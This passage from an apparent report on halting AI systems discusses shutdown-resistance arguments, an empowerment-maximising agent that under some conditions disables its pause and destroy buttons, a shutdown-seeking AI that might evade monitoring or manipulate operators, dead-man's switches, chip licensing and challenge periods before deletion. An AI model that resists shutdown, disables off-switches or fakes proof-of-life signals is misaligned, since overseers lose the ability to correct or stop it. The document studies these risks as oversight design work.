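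Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but once Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. A request to shut down can similarly change an AI agent's choice. The request is a credible sign that carrying on may be disastrous, so it should make the agent more worried about doing so. An agent that cares about what people want would also object to tampering with the shutdown button after such a request, which contradicts Thornley's final assumption.

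This reply assumes that the agent cares at least a little about people. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent could fall well short of that standard and still stop when someone urgently warned it of a catastrophe. His dog often disobeys him, he says, but "he will not eat me". He accepts that some current AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks the evidence is too limited to predict what future systems would do if a catastrophe were at stake.

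Thorstad's argument is weaker for false activations, because a well-informed agent may be able to tell that the alarm is mistaken, and the request then gives it little reason to expect a disaster. Its position is much like that of the robot in the off-switch game, which complies with a fallible person if someone can reverse her mistakes but may not otherwise. Permanence could also make an agent more willing to comply. People rarely destroy something valuable without a good reason, so a request for deletion may be stronger evidence of danger than a request for a pause.

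### Training agents not to care how long they run

If agents resist shutdown because they expect to achieve more by running longer, developers could try to remove their preference for longer runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, who trained agents to have no preference between a long run and a short one. The agents collected coins on a simple grid and could extend the game by reaching a button.

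In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins on a grid. The game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it because a longer game lets it collect more coins. An agent with the new training chooses between the short and long games at random, then collects as many coins as it can in the time available. If the training also worked outside the grid, such an agent would have no reason to resist deletion.

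Thorstad calls the loss of performance a "safety tax". The agent would still choose the short game about half the time even if pressing the button gave it time to collect a thousand extra coins. This loss may be acceptable if agents would otherwise resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but Thorstad thinks nobody has yet shown that they would. Developers who can rely on brief pauses may also have less resistance to remove.

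### An agent that allows a pause but prevents destruction

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the clearest example of an agent that treats the two kinds of shutdown differently. It describes a theoretical agent that aims to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The agent does not try to learn which of those goals people have. Heitzig and Potham measure power in bits, so a person who can reliably choose among eight outcomes has three bits.

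In their shutdown model, the agent helps one person, who has more power while the agent is running. She may have a pause button, which she can press again to restart the agent, and a destroy button. The agent decides which buttons work. A working pause button gives her one extra bit of power because she can choose whether the agent runs, and a working destroy button gives her another. But she loses the agent's help temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it.

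The agent's choice depends on four numbers. Let p be the chance that the person pauses the agent whenever she can, and q the chance that she destroys it. Let d be the number of bits she loses without its help. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much the agent values each future step compared with the one before. If she has plenty of power with or without the agent, the following conditions hold approximately:

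- If pγd is less than 1, the agent enables the pause button. It also enables the destroy button if qγ(1 + d(1 − γp)) is less than 1 − γ.
- If pγd is greater than 1, the agent disables both buttons, unless qγd is less than (1 − γ)(2 − γpd), in which case it enables both.

Heitzig and Potham ran a simulation in which the person has 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it, and γ is 0.99. The table applies their conditions to those values.

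| Chance of a pause | Chance of destruction | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | Enables both buttons |
| 5% | 1% | Enables only the pause button |
| 20% | 1% | Disables both buttons |

With a 5% chance of a pause, the agent leaves the destroy button working only if the chance that she uses it is below about 0.1%. The agent tolerates destruction much less than a pause because a paused agent can return and help again, while a destroyed one cannot. With γ at 0.99, the agent gives those later losses nearly as much weight as present ones, and a less patient agent would tolerate a higher chance of destruction.

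However, the person in this model always has more power with the agent than without it, so the agent never needs stopping. She also presses each button with a fixed probability, whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing from a press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that if a robot treats the human's decision as random like this, deferring is never better than the best of its other choices. An agent that could learn from the person's decision might leave the destroy button working more often.

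Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their agent might sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They are not sure this is undesirable, since the agent refuses only if refusing increases human power by their measure. But the measure could be wrong, or the agent could overestimate how much it helps, and these are among the situations where people would most need the buttons. They call for independent testing of the whole approach. They also suggest making the agent assume that it may break down or become corrupted, so that it does not let people depend on it too much. That assumption might also give it a reason to leave the destroy button working.

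### An agent whose goal is to shut down

Conitzer considers the opposite design, an AI system whose main goal is to shut down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, had already discussed the idea, which Conitzer develops further. The system's developers would put it inside two barriers, with a shutdown button between them. The outer barrier would be as strong as possible, while the inner one would be weak enough that any system with worrying abilities could get through it and reach the button. A less capable system could not reach the button, so it would do its useful work instead.

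If a system's main goal is to be shut down, its developers could create a website that shuts it down as soon as it visits. A system that gained unrestricted internet access could then visit the site before doing anything else online. Conitzer describes this as a tripwire that the system wants to trigger. Other tripwires depend on monitoring, which a system may try to evade.

A system with this goal could also be dangerous. Conitzer warns that it might start other powerful AI systems to make sure it had really shut down, or blow up the world to stop running. If it expected its developers to restart it, it might try to prevent that. Reversibility would then give it a reason to interfere, whereas it makes interference less attractive to most of the other agents described here. Conitzer therefore wants the goal to specify a quick shutdown with little effect on the world, though this is hard to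 define precisely.

Conitzer shows that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions held. For every dangerous system, there must be a less capable one that can already get past the inner barrier. The developers must test such a system before building anything more powerful. The less capable system must press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger AI.

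The last assumption depends entirely on people. After a shutdown, a company could strengthen the inner barrier and turn the system back on. If it did this repeatedly, the system would need greater abilities each time to reach the button, until it could perhaps break through the outer barrier or manipulate its operators instead. Conitzer accepts that restarting could make sense if the developers first studied what had happened and learned enough to proceed safely, but a company losing money each day might not wait that long.

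Deleting the system after it pressed the button would not solve this problem, because the developers could still build a stronger one. The proposal needs a pause followed by restraint from the developers.

The approach could also fail because people come to depend on the system. Conitzer imagines a system that stays inside the inner barrier for years, becomes essential, and then finds a way to shut itself down. Society could return to an earlier model, unless that model had also learned how to shut itself down from some change in the world, such as a widely reported discovery. Conitzer therefore recommends inner barriers that a system gets past either immediately or never.

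### Whether deletion could wrong the system

An AI system might resist deletion without having any experiences or interests, just as a chess program protects its king. Deletion could wrong the system only if it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. Nobody has a reliable test for moral status in current AI systems.

Uncertainty about whether a model has moral status is a reason to avoid deleting it. The option-value argument applies here because deletion might be a serious wrong that nobody could put right, while a pause would leave time to learn more.

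The earlier calculation can also include the possible wrong of deleting a model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has moral status, and that deleting it would then be as bad as losing 1,000 units. The expected moral loss is 10 units. Unlike the loss of useful work, this loss counts even if the model is dangerous, because a dangerous being can still have interests. If a pause prevents 90% of a possible harm of 1,000 units, including the moral loss raises the threshold for deletion from 50% to about 55%. If deletion would be as bad as losing 10,000 units, the expected moral loss is 100 units, and deletion is never better than a pause.

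No one can estimate with much confidence the moral loss from deleting an AI system or the risk of disaster from running it. Assuming a large enough loss could rule out deleting almost any program, just as assuming a large enough risk could rule out running one. The argument for preserving a model is more convincing when storage is cheap and safe, because even a small chance that deletion is a serious wrong can then justify keeping it. The argument is much weaker when the stored model could kill people.

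Deleting an AI system could be permissible even if the system had moral status. Most people think that killing an attacker can be justified in defence of others, but only if nothing less would stop the attack. By that standard, deleting a dangerous model would be wrong if sealing it would protect people just as well, but could be permissible if sealing would fail.

### What stored weights would preserve

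Whether keeping the weights avoids wronging the being depends on what that being is. The weights contain a model's knowledge, abilities and habits in responding, but not its past conversations or the state of any computation under way when it stopped.

If the being that matters is the model, or a character that reappears in all of its conversations, saving the weights preserves nearly everything. But if each instance is a separate being, companies would also have to save every conversation, including customers' private information, and customers might have good reason to object.

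Weights also do nothing while in storage. If deletion harms a being by depriving it of good experiences it could have had, storing it and never running it again deprives it of the same experiences. Preservation is better for the being only if there is a real chance that someone will restart it. That chance may be small for a model that investigators have found dangerous.

Restarting a model could also be bad for it. If a model can suffer, a thief or a careless owner could run thousands of copies in terrible conditions. Deleting the weights would prevent this, so uncertainty about moral status isn't always a reason to keep them. Asking the model what it would prefer may not settle the matter, because its answer depends on how the developer trained it.

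Another objection is that the argument would require developers to keep far too much. A developer saves many intermediate versions of a model during training and discards most of them. If deleting a finished model might be a serious wrong, deleting a nearly finished one might be too. A rule that protects only models people have used is easy to follow, but it draws the line for practical reasons, since being released doesn't give a model interests.

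These objections weaken the moral case for preserving a model, though they don't show that deletion is harmless. The case for keeping the model as evidence is more certain, because it holds whether or not the model has interests.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

The most concrete commitment on this subject is Anthropic's 2025 promise to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The company gives the practical reason that it wants to be able to offer past models again and avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". It also interviews each model before retiring it and stores a report of the interview alongside the weights.

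Anthropic says that retiring a model has drawbacks for users who value it and researchers who want to study it, and may create risks to AI safety and to the model's welfare. Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. The company kept offering the model to subscribers rather than only storing it. In its notices to customers, it also says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

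In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called Anthropic's promises to preserve model weights "excellent first steps" that went beyond anything at other AI companies, but wanted more practical ways for people to keep using old models. One commenter suggested restarting old models from time to time, to better satisfy any wish they had to survive. Another replied that this would involve most of the costs of keeping them running and few of the benefits. The first commenter thought that running a model once a month would need very little computing power, unless the software it depended on was difficult to reinstall.

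The interviews are hard to interpret because Anthropic trains the models it interviews. A model that calmly accepts retirement may have no objection to it, or may have learned to give that answer. Keeping a record is still sensible, since researchers may later find better ways to check what the answers mean.

The promise might also make a model less likely to resist retirement. In the earlier example, an agent that expected to lose only 1 unit of work had little reason to interfere with a shutdown. Storage would have a similar effect only if the model expected someone to run it again. A model that cared about finishing a particular task might gain nothing from storage while the task went undone.

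Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights may not cover the models for which it matters most. If a model behaves dangerously in early tests, the company may halt it before releasing it or using it significantly, and its weights would then fall outside the commitment. Investigators would have good reason to study that model, but the company might be more eager to delete it than to delete a retired model that had served customers safely for years.

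## Automatic halts that fire when a signal stops

Unlike most of the halts described so far, a dead-man's switch doesn't need anyone to decide to stop the system. It stops the system when a signal stops arriving, much as some trains brake when the driver lets go of a pedal. This is useful in an emergency that leaves the people in charge dead or locked out. But the switch also fires if they are safe and still have access but the network loses their signal, so it matters whether anyone can reverse the halt.

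### How a dead-man's switch works

The switch needs a timer and a rule for deciding which proof-of-life signals are valid. Each valid signal resets the timer. If the timer runs out, the switch halts the system.

*Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, an online forum post, describes a simple design in which a cluster of AI chips gets its power through an electric switch, and a mechanical timer turns the switch off unless a human operator resets the timer. In another version, the operators have a week to reset the timer. If they don't, the switch shuts down almost all processing and memory but leaves enough running to avoid permanently damaging the weights of a model in training.

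A dead-man's switch is most useful against someone who can block messages, because blocking its proof-of-life signal makes it fire. An "off" command has to arrive to work, and Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send one to stolen chips in a shielded room with no internet connection.

The drawback is that anyone can stop the system by cutting a cable. If the switch deletes the model, a rival that blocks the signal for long enough can destroy weights it could not have reached directly.

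### Whose presence the signal proves

A signal can show that the operators are at work, that the institution overseeing them still approves, or that the AI system is working properly. The designer has to choose which of these the signal will show, because its absence means something different in each case. If the operators stop checking in, the system may still be working properly, but nobody is supervising it. If a regulator stops renewing a licence, it may have discovered a danger, or its staff may be furloughed because the legislature has not passed a budget.

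Neither kind of silence is much evidence that the model is dangerous. Silence from an independent monitor is better evidence if the monitor signals only after checking that the system has passed its tests and that complete logs are arriving. Even then, the monitor may have crashed. The AI system should not send this signal itself, because a system that is sabotaging its owner can easily keep sending it.

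The switch also has to reject forgeries. An intruder could record yesterday's signal and send it again today. Petrie's chips prevent this by generating a nonce, a random number used only once. The authority that approves the chip's use signs a licence for that number with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. An old licence fails because the number has changed. With a 128-bit nonce, the chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier licences is about 1 in 10^25. The chip stores only the public half of the key, so an attacker who takes it apart cannot find the secret half.

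A valid signature proves that somebody used the key, but not that they did so freely. A kidnapper could force an operator to send the signal, and a manipulative AI system might persuade one to. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch them off but also calls for help, and the operator could have a similar code. Another defence is to require signals from several people in different places. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, writes that in Britain two authorised operators handle the prime minister's nuclear firing order at every stage, and two officers on the submarine, neither of them the captain, authenticate it.

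An operator tired of hourly check-ins could write a program to send them, and the signal would then be evidence only that the program was running.

The person who controls the signal could also misuse it. A commenter on the forum post imagined a respected employee threatening an AI system with "virtual-death" unless it did what the employee wanted. That threat would be weaker if someone else could lift the halt.

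### Lost signals and long outages

When a signal stops, the sender may have failed or its messages may be late. If there is no limit on how long a message can take, no waiting time can separate these cases with certainty. A switch that fires after ten hours of silence has received the same messages whether the sender has crashed or its latest messages will arrive an hour later. Waiting twelve hours leaves the same problem with messages that take longer than twelve. Distributed-computing theorists regard this as a basic limit on machines that communicate by sending messages. As a result, a rule that always detects a crashed machine will sometimes classify a slow machine as crashed.

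Designers therefore have to accept a low rate of mistakes. Suppose operators send a signal every hour and the network loses 1% of signals, independently. A year has 8,760 hours, so a switch that fires after one missed signal would halt the system about 88 times a year for no reason. The table shows what happens if the switch waits for several misses in a row.

| Missed signals in a row before the halt | Time from the operators' disappearance to the halt | False activations per year |
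|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1 hour | 88 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 hours | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 hours | 0.009 |

Waiting for three misses reduces false activations to about one in 114 years.

Even the most sensitive of these switches does little harm if it only pauses the system. If each halt lasts an hour, until the next signal arrives, the system is off for about 1% of the year. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1 unit of loss for every two weeks of pause, that is about a quarter of a unit a year, though this understates how much 88 interruptions would annoy customers. But if one missed signal deleted the model, the operator would lose the model after an average of 100 hours, or just over four days, at a loss of 100 units.

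The formula underestimates false halts because it treats each missed signal as independent, while signals tend to go missing together. When a digger cuts a cable, every signal is lost until someone repairs it. If operators send a signal every minute and the switch fires after five misses in a row, the formula gives a response within five minutes and a false halt about once in 19,000 years. But one six-hour outage a year would set off that switch every year. It would also set off the switch that waits for three hourly signals, more than 100 times as often as the table suggests.

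The waiting time must therefore be longer than the longest plausible outage. If a storm could cut off a data centre for two days, the switch must wait for more than two days, and an AI system that had locked out its operators could act unchecked during that time. OpenAI's staff, by comparison, have only 30 minutes to rule out an alarm. A dead-man's switch with a two-day timer is a reasonable backup in case nobody can respond to an alarm, but it is far too slow to be the main defence.

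A second channel can shorten the wait. If a cable and a satellite link each failed for six hours once a year, independently, their failures would overlap only about once in 730 years. A switch that fired only when both were silent could wait a few hours instead of a few days. But the channels would need separate power supplies, buildings and suppliers, or one fault could disable both.

The operator can also set up the halt in stages. For example, the system might lose internet access after three hours without a signal and stop altogether after two days.

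### A healthy rocket

On May 25, 2017, Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, a contractor's ground equipment lost contact with the rocket. Safety officials followed standard procedure and ended the flight by shutting down its engines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). Rocket Lab's account of its investigation, published by SpaceNews, says the rocket was on course for orbit and working as planned.

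The fault was in the equipment that turned the rocket's radio signals into position data for the safety officials. The contractor had not switched on forward error correction, a feature that repairs garbled data, which left much of the position data corrupt. When investigators replayed the recorded radio signals through correctly configured equipment, the problem disappeared. The replay is strong evidence for this explanation. Rocket Lab had an interest in blaming a contractor instead of its rocket, but the US Federal Aviation Administration oversaw the investigation.

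Spaceflight Now reports that a safety officer sent the termination command, so a person made the final decision. That did not save the rocket, because the procedure treated the loss of data as itself a reason to terminate. Putting a person between the timer and the halt helps only if that person has other information and is allowed to use it.

Rocket Lab's own receivers had not suffered similar data losses, so a rule that ended the flight only when both sets of data failed would have saved it. But the safety officials would then have depended partly on the company whose rocket they were overseeing. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it relied on a developer's assurance that its system was fine.

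The procedure may still have been right. Nobody can pause a rocket in flight, and one that goes off course untracked could kill people. Rocket Lab could also replace the rocket, and it authorised the production of four more after the investigation. An operator who loses contact with an AI system can usually pause it instead.

### The letters of last resort

The commanders of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines have to be ready for a longer loss of contact. Each new prime minister writes them identical letters to open if an attack seems to have destroyed the British government. A submarine on patrol stays hidden by not transmitting, so a commander who hears nothing cannot ask why without risking detection.

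Gower, a retired rear admiral who worked on the nuclear command system from 2008 to 2014, says that a commander may open the letter only after a long process with many stages, which he does not list. According to the best-known story, one of the last checks is whether *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, is still on the air. Gower does not mention this check, but he discusses only public information and leaves out a great deal, so his silence is weak evidence against the story.

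The story comes mainly from the historian Peter Hennessy. The Independent quotes him as saying that the programme is the final check, after a "highly secret number of days", while Arms Control Wonk (2007) quotes him as calling it "one of the very last tests". Accounts of the wait differ. Business Insider attributes a figure of three days to Hennessy but also quotes him as saying "a few days". New Atlas' *The long goodbye* (2026) gives 48 hours without a source, and The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* presents a few days as a rumour. Hackaday's *Requiem For Long Wave, As The BBC Goes Silent* (2026) calls the story "probably-apocryphal". Hennessy had access to official papers for his research, so the radio check may well be real, but the reported waiting times are little more than guesses.

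The procedure for Britain's earlier Polaris submarines is somewhat clearer. In 1983, a commander was to act if there had evidently been a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval communications from the country had stopped for four hours. The commander would first open a letter from the head of the fleet, which set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter, so four hours of silence led to another check before any launch.

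Even the prime minister's letter might not order a launch. *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, lists the alternatives as holding fire, joining a surviving ally, or leaving the decision to the commander.

On June 27, 2026, the BBC stopped broadcasting Radio 4 on long wave, the band that submarines were said to use. The technology was nearing the end of its life, according to the Irish Times' *BBC shuts down long wave radio service after almost a century* (2026). The BBC had expected the closure since 2022, so the navy had years to find another check if it needed one. An AI company could accidentally stop its own proof-of-life signal without warning, by letting a security certificate expire or moving the sender to a new server.

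Gower says that each submarine practises continuous reception for part of its patrol, and that an independent group in the defence ministry has records of how reliably signals arrived on every patrol since 1968. An AI operator would need similar records to choose a sensible waiting time, although even decades of them might not include the worst possible outage.

### Chips that need a licence

Petrie's design would build a dead-man's switch into AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as routing data. A block performs its operation only while its usage allowance is above zero. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, a valid licence raises it, and each operation lowers it by one.

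An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

A licence has to last long enough to outlast a network failure. Petrie suggests a period of days, which would give the authorities time to restore the connection or to deliver new licences by satellite or even on a storage device carried to the site. A shorter licence would stop a stolen chip sooner, but it would also stop more legitimate users during an outage.

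An expired licence normally leads to a pause. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until it receives a new licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of licensing a "controllable pause button". The term seems right because the halt destroys neither the chip nor any model's weights.

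The pause could still become permanent by accident. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would never work again, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. The keys also need protection from theft, since a thief could issue unlimited licences. Requiring several parties to approve each licence reduces that risk but makes it more likely that a licence won't arrive in time. If five governments each independently met 99% of deadlines, a rule requiring all five to approve would block about 5% of licences, while a rule requiring any three would block about one in 100,000. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an unsolved problem.

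Licensing a whole chip is also imprecise, because an expired licence would stop everything running on that chip, whether it was a suspect model or a hospital's brain-scan software. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks.

Ansari considers hardware off-switches technically plausible but says no working prototypes exist. Leading chip firms might need 18 months to four years to develop the related technology of on-chip metering, which could then take another four years to become widespread. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier proposed a weaker version of the off-switch that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. Existing chips with suitable security features might support it within a year, but physical attacks would be more likely to defeat it.

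### Chips that disable themselves for good

Some designs also react to tampering with the chip. An attacker might use a laser or a sudden voltage change to make a circuit skip a security check. Petrie suggests adding detectors that would respond by resetting the usage allowance, so a new licence would get the chip working again.

Ansari describes a harsher response in FlexHEG, another design that Petrie worked on. Its tamper-proof case encloses a processor that supervises the AI chip. If sensors detect a physical break-in, the system wipes its secrets and can blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip.

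Permanently disabling a chip is easier to justify when a sensor detects someone cutting into the case than when a signal is missed. The sensor provides direct evidence of an attack, and an attacker who has the chip could otherwise keep trying until something worked. A false alarm usually disables only one chip. If an operator had 100,000 chips and 1 in 10,000 wrongly disabled itself each year, the operator would have to replace ten a year. The danger is that a bad batch of sensors or an earthquake could disable thousands of chips at once.

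Losing the wiped secrets could matter more than losing the chip. If the secrets included the only key to a model's encrypted weights, a break-in at one site or a faulty sensor would make the model unrecoverable. A chip with this kind of tamper response should therefore never hold the only copy of such a key.

### What silence can justify

A lost signal can justify a pause even if the cause is usually harmless. Suppose an ordinary outage triggers the switch once a year, and operators lose control of a dangerous system once a century. About 1% of halts would then be responses to a real loss of control. That is ten times the earlier threshold for a two-week pause, but far below the 50% needed to justify deletion when a pause prevents 90% of the harm.

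A longer wait would rule out more harmless outages, but it would not show that the model was dangerous. If nobody has heard from the operators for a month, they have probably gone, perhaps because their company went bankrupt, but the model they left behind may be safe.

Abandoned weights may be unguarded, and a thief could take them even if the model had never misbehaved. The switch can protect them by sealing the model instead of deleting it. It would erase the working key at the abandoned site and leave recovery to the independent parties who held shares of the key. If a network fault had stopped the signal, the operator would lose a few days while those parties restored the key.

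Before anyone deletes the model, somebody should find out why the signal stopped, either by visiting the site or by using a separate channel. The earlier conditions for deletion, including strong evidence of danger, would still apply. British practice on nuclear weapons also favors waiting. Gower says that nobody can recall or destroy a missile after launch, so officials would advise a prime minister with any doubts to delay the order until the last safe moment.

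Deletion should also require an explicit, authenticated order, so that a lost message can never cause a deletion. If nobody is left to send the order, the weights should stay sealed. Any countdown to deletion, during which people can contest the decision, should start with the order, not with the loss of the signal.

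## Challenge periods before a halt becomes permanent

An authority can pause an AI model at once, announce that it intends to delete the model, and wait a fixed number of days while people who think the order is mistaken contest it. This wait is the challenge period. The pause deals with the emergency, so the authority can take longer over the deletion.

### A deletion that took effect immediately

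In 2017, a deletion with no challenge period stopped some users of Ethereum, a public ledger (or blockchain) that many computers maintain together, from sending money from their digital wallets. The wallets, made by the company Parity Technologies, required several people to approve a payment, and all relied on one shared program, called a library, to send it. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* explains that nobody had run the library's set-up function, and that whoever ran it first would become the library's owner. On November 6, a user called devops199 ran it and then used the owner's power to delete the library. Condon's *Postmortem* describes the user as experimenting with a method from an earlier hack.

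The deletion froze 513,774 ether, Ethereum's currency, in 587 wallets. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* valued the ether at $162 million. Someone had pointed out the flaw in August and recommended that Parity run the set-up function itself, but Parity had not. In December the company proposed changing Ethereum so that people could revive deleted programs. By then the frozen money was worth $242 million, according to Hacking Distributed's *Ether Resurrection* (2017). Ethereum's users could not agree on a rescue, and the money stayed frozen.

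If the delete command had disabled the library for a week before erasing it, payments would have failed at once, the wallets' owners would have complained, and devops199, who had deleted the library by accident, could have cancelled the deletion. But a malicious owner of the library would have let the week run out. A challenge period therefore protects against malicious orders as well as careless ones only if someone other than the person who gave the order can stop it.

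### Encryption keys with a waiting period

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, already requires a waiting period before a customer's encryption key is deleted. The customer can choose 7 to 30 days, and the default is 30. The key stops working when the customer schedules the deletion, but the customer can cancel until the period ends. After that, nobody can normally read the data that the key protected. An AI company that encrypted every copy of a model's weights with one such key could delete the model by deleting the key.

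AWS does not record how much data a key has encrypted, so customers may not know what they would lose by deleting it. AWS suggests setting an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use the key during the waiting period. Failed requests to a paused AI model would similarly reveal users the authority did not know about, such as a hospital that reached the model through another company's software.

AWS's *Cancel key deletion* says that after a customer cancels the deletion of a cryptographic key, the key stays disabled until the customer enables it. A power to halt AI systems should also treat cancelling a model's deletion and restarting the model as separate decisions, because a good reason to keep a model may not justify restarting it.

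The AWS system also has gaps that an AI authority would have to close. Servers that have already unlocked their data can keep using it until they next need the key, so disabling the key would not stop a model already loaded into memory. Someone would have to shut down each running instance separately. When customers keep keys in their own dedicated hardware, a backup may still contain a key that AWS has deleted.

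### How long the period should last

A longer period gives people more time to discover that an order is mistaken, but it also gives a dangerous model more time to escape or a thief more time to steal it. Let q be the chance that the order is mistaken and V the value lost by deleting a safe model. Let λ be the daily rate at which mistakes come to light, h the daily chance that a dangerous model gets out of the pause, and L the loss if it does. If the period lasts T days, the expected loss is approximately

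qV·exp(−λT) + (1 − q)hLT

The first term is the loss from mistakes that nobody finds in time, which shrinks as T grows. The second is the loss from escapes, which increases by the same amount each day. Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as the first term falls by more than the second rises. The best length is where the two changes are equal:

T = (1/λ) · ln[qVλ / ((1 − q)hL)]

Suppose the order has a 10% chance of being mistaken, deleting a safe model loses 100 units, and an escape loses 1,000. Mistakes come to light at a rate of 0.2 a day, or after five days on average, and the daily chance of escape is 0.01%. The challenge period with the lowest expected loss is then about 15.5 days. Deleting the model immediately has an expected loss of 10 units, compared with 3.1 after 7 days, 1.8 after 15.5 days and 2.7 after 30. In this example, a period about twice as long as the best one does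 much less harm than not waiting at all.

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Best period |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.5 days |
| The order has a 35% chance of being mistaken | 23.4 days |
| The order has a 1% chance of being mistaken | 3.5 days |
| The daily chance of escape is 0.001% | 27.0 days |
| The daily chance of escape is 0.1% | 4.0 days |
| The daily chance of escape is about 0.22% or more | None |
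| Mistakes come to light at a rate of 0.05 a day | 34.3 days |
| Mistakes come to light at a rate of 0.009 a day or less | None |

The last two rows change the best period in opposite directions. Slower investigators need more time, up to a point. But if they find almost nothing, each extra day adds risk and hardly any information, so the authority should either delete the model at once or find better investigators. Better storage also lengthens the best period, by 11.5 days if it cuts the chance of escape to a tenth.

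### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is that a challenge can succeed when it should fail. In the example, the model has a 90% chance of being dangerous. If the challenge process had even a 1% chance of putting a dangerous model back into service, and the model then did 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss would rise by 9 units, which would wipe out the benefit of the challenge period. A successful challenge should therefore cancel the deletion but leave the model paused. Restarting it should require another decision based on stronger evidence of safety.

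The formula also assumes that investigators discover mistakes at a steady rate. The decisive evidence may instead be one test that takes 20 days, and a period of 15.5 days would end before the result. Investigators may also never discover some mistakes. If they could discover only half, the best period would fall to 12 days, and no period would prevent the 5 units of expected loss from the other half.

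The chance of escape may not be constant either, because a thief or an employee who wants to smuggle out a copy has a deadline once they know the deletion date. The authority can publish the date but should keep the storage site secret.

Finally, the formula assumes that deleting the model is better than keeping it sealed. In this example, holding the model adds 0.09 units of expected loss a day, so after about 111 days the expected loss from waiting equals the expected loss from deleting immediately. If the weights are stored much more safely, that point may be decades away, and the authority should reconsider whether to delete the model at all.

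### Seven days on a blockchain

The formula needs estimates that nobody has for AI. Engineers who build optimistic rollups have instead set challenge periods by adding up the time each necessary step might take.

An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from Ethereum and then posts the results there. Ethereum accepts a result unless someone disputes it within about a week, and users who want to move their money back to Ethereum have to wait until that window closes. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, by the rollup monitor L2BEAT, says that most of the week is for dealing with an attack, though people often think it is for the dispute itself. In such an attack, whoever controls most of the computers that confirm Ethereum's transactions blocks the challenger's messages. L2BEAT allows one day to detect the attack, five to change Ethereum to exclude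 the attackers, and one for the dispute. A commenter on the post called the total somewhat arbitrary, because Ethereum's response to a large theft, the DAO hack, had taken nearly a month.

*AGNT2* (2026), a design for a network of AI agents that trade with one another, sets a much shorter challenge window of one hour. It allows up to 12 minutes to fetch the data, check it, and prepare and submit a proof, and the rest of the hour leaves a wide margin for failures.

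An AI authority could do the same. Suppose it needs 2 days to notify users, 3 to give outside experts access to the model, 14 to run the slowest test and 2 for the experts to write up their findings. The total is 21 days before adding any margin. In the illustrative case, the expected loss after 21 days is about 2.0 units, barely more than the minimum, so the pause is secure enough for the experts to finish.

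The seven-day window is already changing. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* lowered the group's minimum to five days for rollups at an intermediate stage of development, on the grounds that these already depend on a council that can change the system instantly. According to the update, the window at Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, was only 6 days and 8 hours because its programmers had assumed that Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 13 seconds, rather than the current 12. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum ZK Settlement Plan Could Cut Withdrawals From Days To Hours* describes a plan to shorten Arbitrum's wait much further, though the plan still needed a vote.

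Base, a rollup run by the company Coinbase, bases the length of its challenge period on the evidence. Base's *Proof System* explains that a result with one kind of proof waits seven days, while a result with two kinds waits one. One proof comes from secure hardware, and the other is a mathematical proof that anyone may submit. The system went live on May 28, 2026, according to Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026). The formula also supports a shorter period when there is more evidence. If a second, independent kind of evidence cut the chance of a mistaken order from 10% to 1%, the best period would fall from 15.5 days to 3.5. Two alarms based on the same logs would not justify such a cut, because they are not independent.

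Rollup disputes are easier to settle conclusively than disputes over AI systems. Arbitrum requires the parties to narrow their disagreement to a single step of computation, which Ethereum can then check. No such check can establish that an AI model is dangerous, so a challenge may end without a clear answer, and the rules have to cover that outcome.

### Who may challenge a deletion

The developer should be able to challenge a halt before it becomes permanent, because it knows the model best. Users who depend on the model should also be able to, since they can show what would be lost if it were deleted. Independent experts should have the same right because they have less to gain from either outcome and may find technical mistakes that the developer is unwilling to admit.

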